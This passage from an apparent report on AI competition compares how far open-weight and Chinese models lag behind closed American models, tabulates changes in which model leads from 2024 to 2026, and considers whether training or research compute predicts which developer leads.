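| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's delay grew from 64 days in November to 93 in December only because the figure rises by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Comparing models at release is therefore fairer. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1's release.

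*How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the delay on another Artificial Analysis index shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Dborin extended a similar trend and jokingly predicted that the delay would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a delay of 93 days on that date. Dborin's average delay across all 18 benchmarks, however, barely changed over time.

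Epoch AI is the main exception. Its estimate of the average delay rose from three months, or 7 points on its index, to four months, or 8 points, which is too small a change to establish a trend.

Analysts who compare scores instead of dates see the gap narrowing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, and the two figures may not use the same method. A percentage gap can also shrink because the leading model is already near a benchmark's maximum score.

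The comparison is confounded because Chinese developers also train on American models' output. This may explain much of why the gap is small, and it means that part of their progress may have depended on American developers' compute. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can stay within months of the leaders with a small fraction of their chips, at least while the leaders sell their models and researchers publish their methods.

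Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world, is a second comparison. Its Ergo model led the American open-weight models on 3 December but was 177 days behind the closed models, a lag almost three months longer than Moonshot's. Amazon rents many of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Owning chips is therefore a poor guide to model quality unless the owner devotes them to building models and does so well.

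### How often has the leader changed?

OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly the best model for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then the lead has passed between companies at least six times, counting changes across different rankings. Raschka's delays help date some of these changes, because each delay starts from the first closed model to reach a given score, and that model must have set a new record.

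| Date | Model that took or shared first place | Company | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | Progress Index |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | Progress Index |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Chatbot Arena |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Progress Index |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Progress Index |
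| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, level with Astra | Anthropic | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| By 3 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Progress Index |

The true number of changes is almost certainly higher, since the table has no entries between March 2025 and June 2026. Some changes came close together. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that when Astra launched on 3 September, two days after Fable 5.1, it beat that model on many tests.

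The leader also depends on the subject and the index. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scores 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra was ahead in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was first on Artificial Analysis's main index on 23 October with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was second with 55. Astra, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. On that index, a Chinese developer's model scored higher than the model with the largest known training run.

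The size of the final training run is a poor guide to which developer leads. GPT-4.5 had more pre-training than o3 but was less capable, and Astra has shared first place with Opus 5.5, which may have taken much less compute to train. The seven largest known runs include runs by Meta and xAI, but the four models that Epoch AI named at the top of its index in October all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

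Total compute is a somewhat better guide to which developers lead. The same three companies used the most compute of any AI developers at the end of 2025, ahead of Meta and SpaceXAI. But the ranking within the three doesn't match their compute. Anthropic had the least, but it led several times in 2026 and passed OpenAI in reported revenue that year.

Research compute may be the fairest comparison, because chips that serve customers don't directly improve the next model. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and development, and Anthropic used about 60%. At those shares of their year-end totals, OpenAI would have about 870,000 H100e for research and Anthropic about 710,000, a ratio of 1.2. The equation from the 809 models predicts that a developer with 1.2 times as much training compute would score only about one point higher on a test where the follower scores 80%. With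 the two companies this close, the lead would probably change often even if compute mattered a great deal.

A large and lasting difference in research compute between two leading developers would be a better test, but no such difference has existed. Even if it had, it would be hard to separate cause from effect, because good models also bring in the revenue that pays for more compute.
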